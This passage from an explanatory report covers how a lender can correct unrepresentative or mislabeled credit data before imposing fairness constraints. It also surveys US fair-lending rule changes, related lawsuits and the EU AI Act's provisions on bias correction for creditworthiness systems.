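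The other setting raises group A's share of the whole population, including the test set, from 50% to 70%. Nobody is missing from the records as a result, so this isn't really representation bias. The change also made little difference. Without a penalty or a repair, group B's true positive rate fell from 0.83 to 0.81.

In the streaming experiments, the unconstrained models used a single growing tree, but the constrained ones used boosted trees because the constraint method didn't work with a single growing tree. The rankings from those experiments therefore reflect differences between two kinds of model as well as two kinds of repair. This makes the simulation better evidence of how the constraints affect approvals than of which constraint a lender should use.

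### Correcting the mix of people before imposing fairness

The fixed weights in the loan simulation hardly changed group B's approvals, because weights that depend only on group do not alter the ratio of good to bad labels within a group. Such weights can help when a single rule fits a rare group poorly because most of the records come from other groups.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, studied how much extra weight to give. They assume correct labels and records that are typical of each group, so only the group proportions are wrong. Full correction makes the protected group count for its share of the people the model will judge. But if the group has few records, each then carries a great deal of weight, and the model follows their random quirks. The best weight lies in between:

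share used in training = (1 − γ) × share among future applicants + γ × share in the records

γ is between 0 and 1, and a lender can choose it by testing several values on held-out data. γ should be larger when the group has few records or when the same rule nearly fits both groups. If one rule fits both exactly, the correction is unnecessary, which is consistent with the finding that random under-representation often does little harm.

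In a simulation with 2,000 records, the protected group made up 10% of the records but 50% of the people to be judged. Weighting the group up to the full 50% gave each of its records nine times the weight of any other record, while weighting it up to 30% gave each about four times the weight. The average prediction error was lowest at 30%, at 0.542, compared with 0.556 at 50% and 0.551 with no reweighting, but these differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

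The researchers' larger point is that a fairness constraint can seem to improve accuracy merely because it happens to give a neglected group more influence. In an example using the Adult data, they trained models on 1,000 records, 5% of them for women, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. A model with a demographic parity constraint was 76.2% accurate and one without it 74.8%, so the constraint seemed to add 1.4 points. After they corrected the proportions, the model without the constraint reached 77.5%, so the constraint seemed to lower accuracy by 1.3 points.

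The reasoning is sound, but the example is weak. Given the shares of men and women with high incomes in Adult, predicting a low income for everyone would be about 79% accurate on such a test set, better than all three models. In another experiment, where women made up only 1% of 1,000 records, an uncorrected model reached 82.3% accuracy. Elsewhere, Asiaee and Aryan put the true loss of accuracy from demographic parity at 4.6 points, from 83.1% to 78.5%. The constrained model is then no more accurate than one that gives nobody a positive prediction, which would also satisfy demographic parity.

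When the omission depends on the label, a lender needs to correct base rates as well as proportions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a method that estimates each group's true base rate from new applicants with unknown outcomes, adjusts the scores to match, and then sets the cutoffs.

The share of good borrowers can be estimated in the running example, even if half of the protected group's good borrowers are missing from the records. Among those still in the records, 56% of the good borrowers and 25% of the bad ones have a chance of repaying above 0.8. Half of all new applicants are above that level, which is possible only if 80% of the group are good borrowers. The share in the records is 67%, which means odds of 2 instead of 4, so the lender doubles everyone's odds and approves the right 50%. Reweighing reached only 39% because its target was the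 average base rate in the flawed records.

The same calculation fails when labels are flipped. If a tenth of the good borrowers are marked bad, 34% of the recorded bad borrowers are above 0.8 instead of 25%. The estimate is then 72%, the same as the recorded figure, so the lender corrects nothing.

### What a lender may lawfully do

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Outside mortgage lending, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, generally prevents a lender from even asking about an applicant's race. A lender that wants to repair its model may therefore have to guess who belongs to which group, as the audited online platform did. The repairs also differ in when they need this information:

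| Repair | Needs group during development | Needs each new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| Removing group membership | No | No |
| Reweighing or massaging | Yes | No, unless the model uses it as an input |
| Constrained training | Yes | No, unless the model uses it as an input |
| Separate cutoffs or adjusted decisions | Yes | Yes |

Separate cutoffs and the reject option carry the clearest legal risk, because a lender using them can treat two applicants with the same file differently based on race or sex. Reweighing can produce a model that does not take an applicant's group as an input, but the lender has still used group membership to train it, and the legal position is less clear. Software documentation does not settle these questions. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example that applies two repairs to a model of loan defaults, explicitly addresses fairness rather than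 legal compliance.

US lenders also face changing rules on disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to end liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special purpose credit programs, which let a lender offer credit on special terms to a group that might otherwise be refused. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B.

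On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court to challenge those changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which published Rouzer's account, and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls the case the second against the rule.

New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The dispute matters for model repairs because a lender could face one claim for leaving a gap between groups and another for the method it used to close it.

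Special purpose credit programs offered a way to lend more to groups that past decisions excluded, and repayment records from those loans could have filled some of the gaps in the data. The programs have since lost federal support. In June 2026, the CFPB withdrew a 2020 advisory opinion on them (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged them (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Place (2026), in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, describes the August action as forbidding the programs and reports that some banks had already closed theirs.

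A US lender can still correct faults in its records without using group membership in its decisions, for example by re-checking doubtful labels or making experimental loans to a random sample of applicants. But it would need some information about group membership to see whether the corrections had narrowed a gap between groups.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5) allows their developers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. They do not need this exception to process data on sex and age, which are not in the specially protected category, but ordinary data protection and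 equality law still applies. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its duties on these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.
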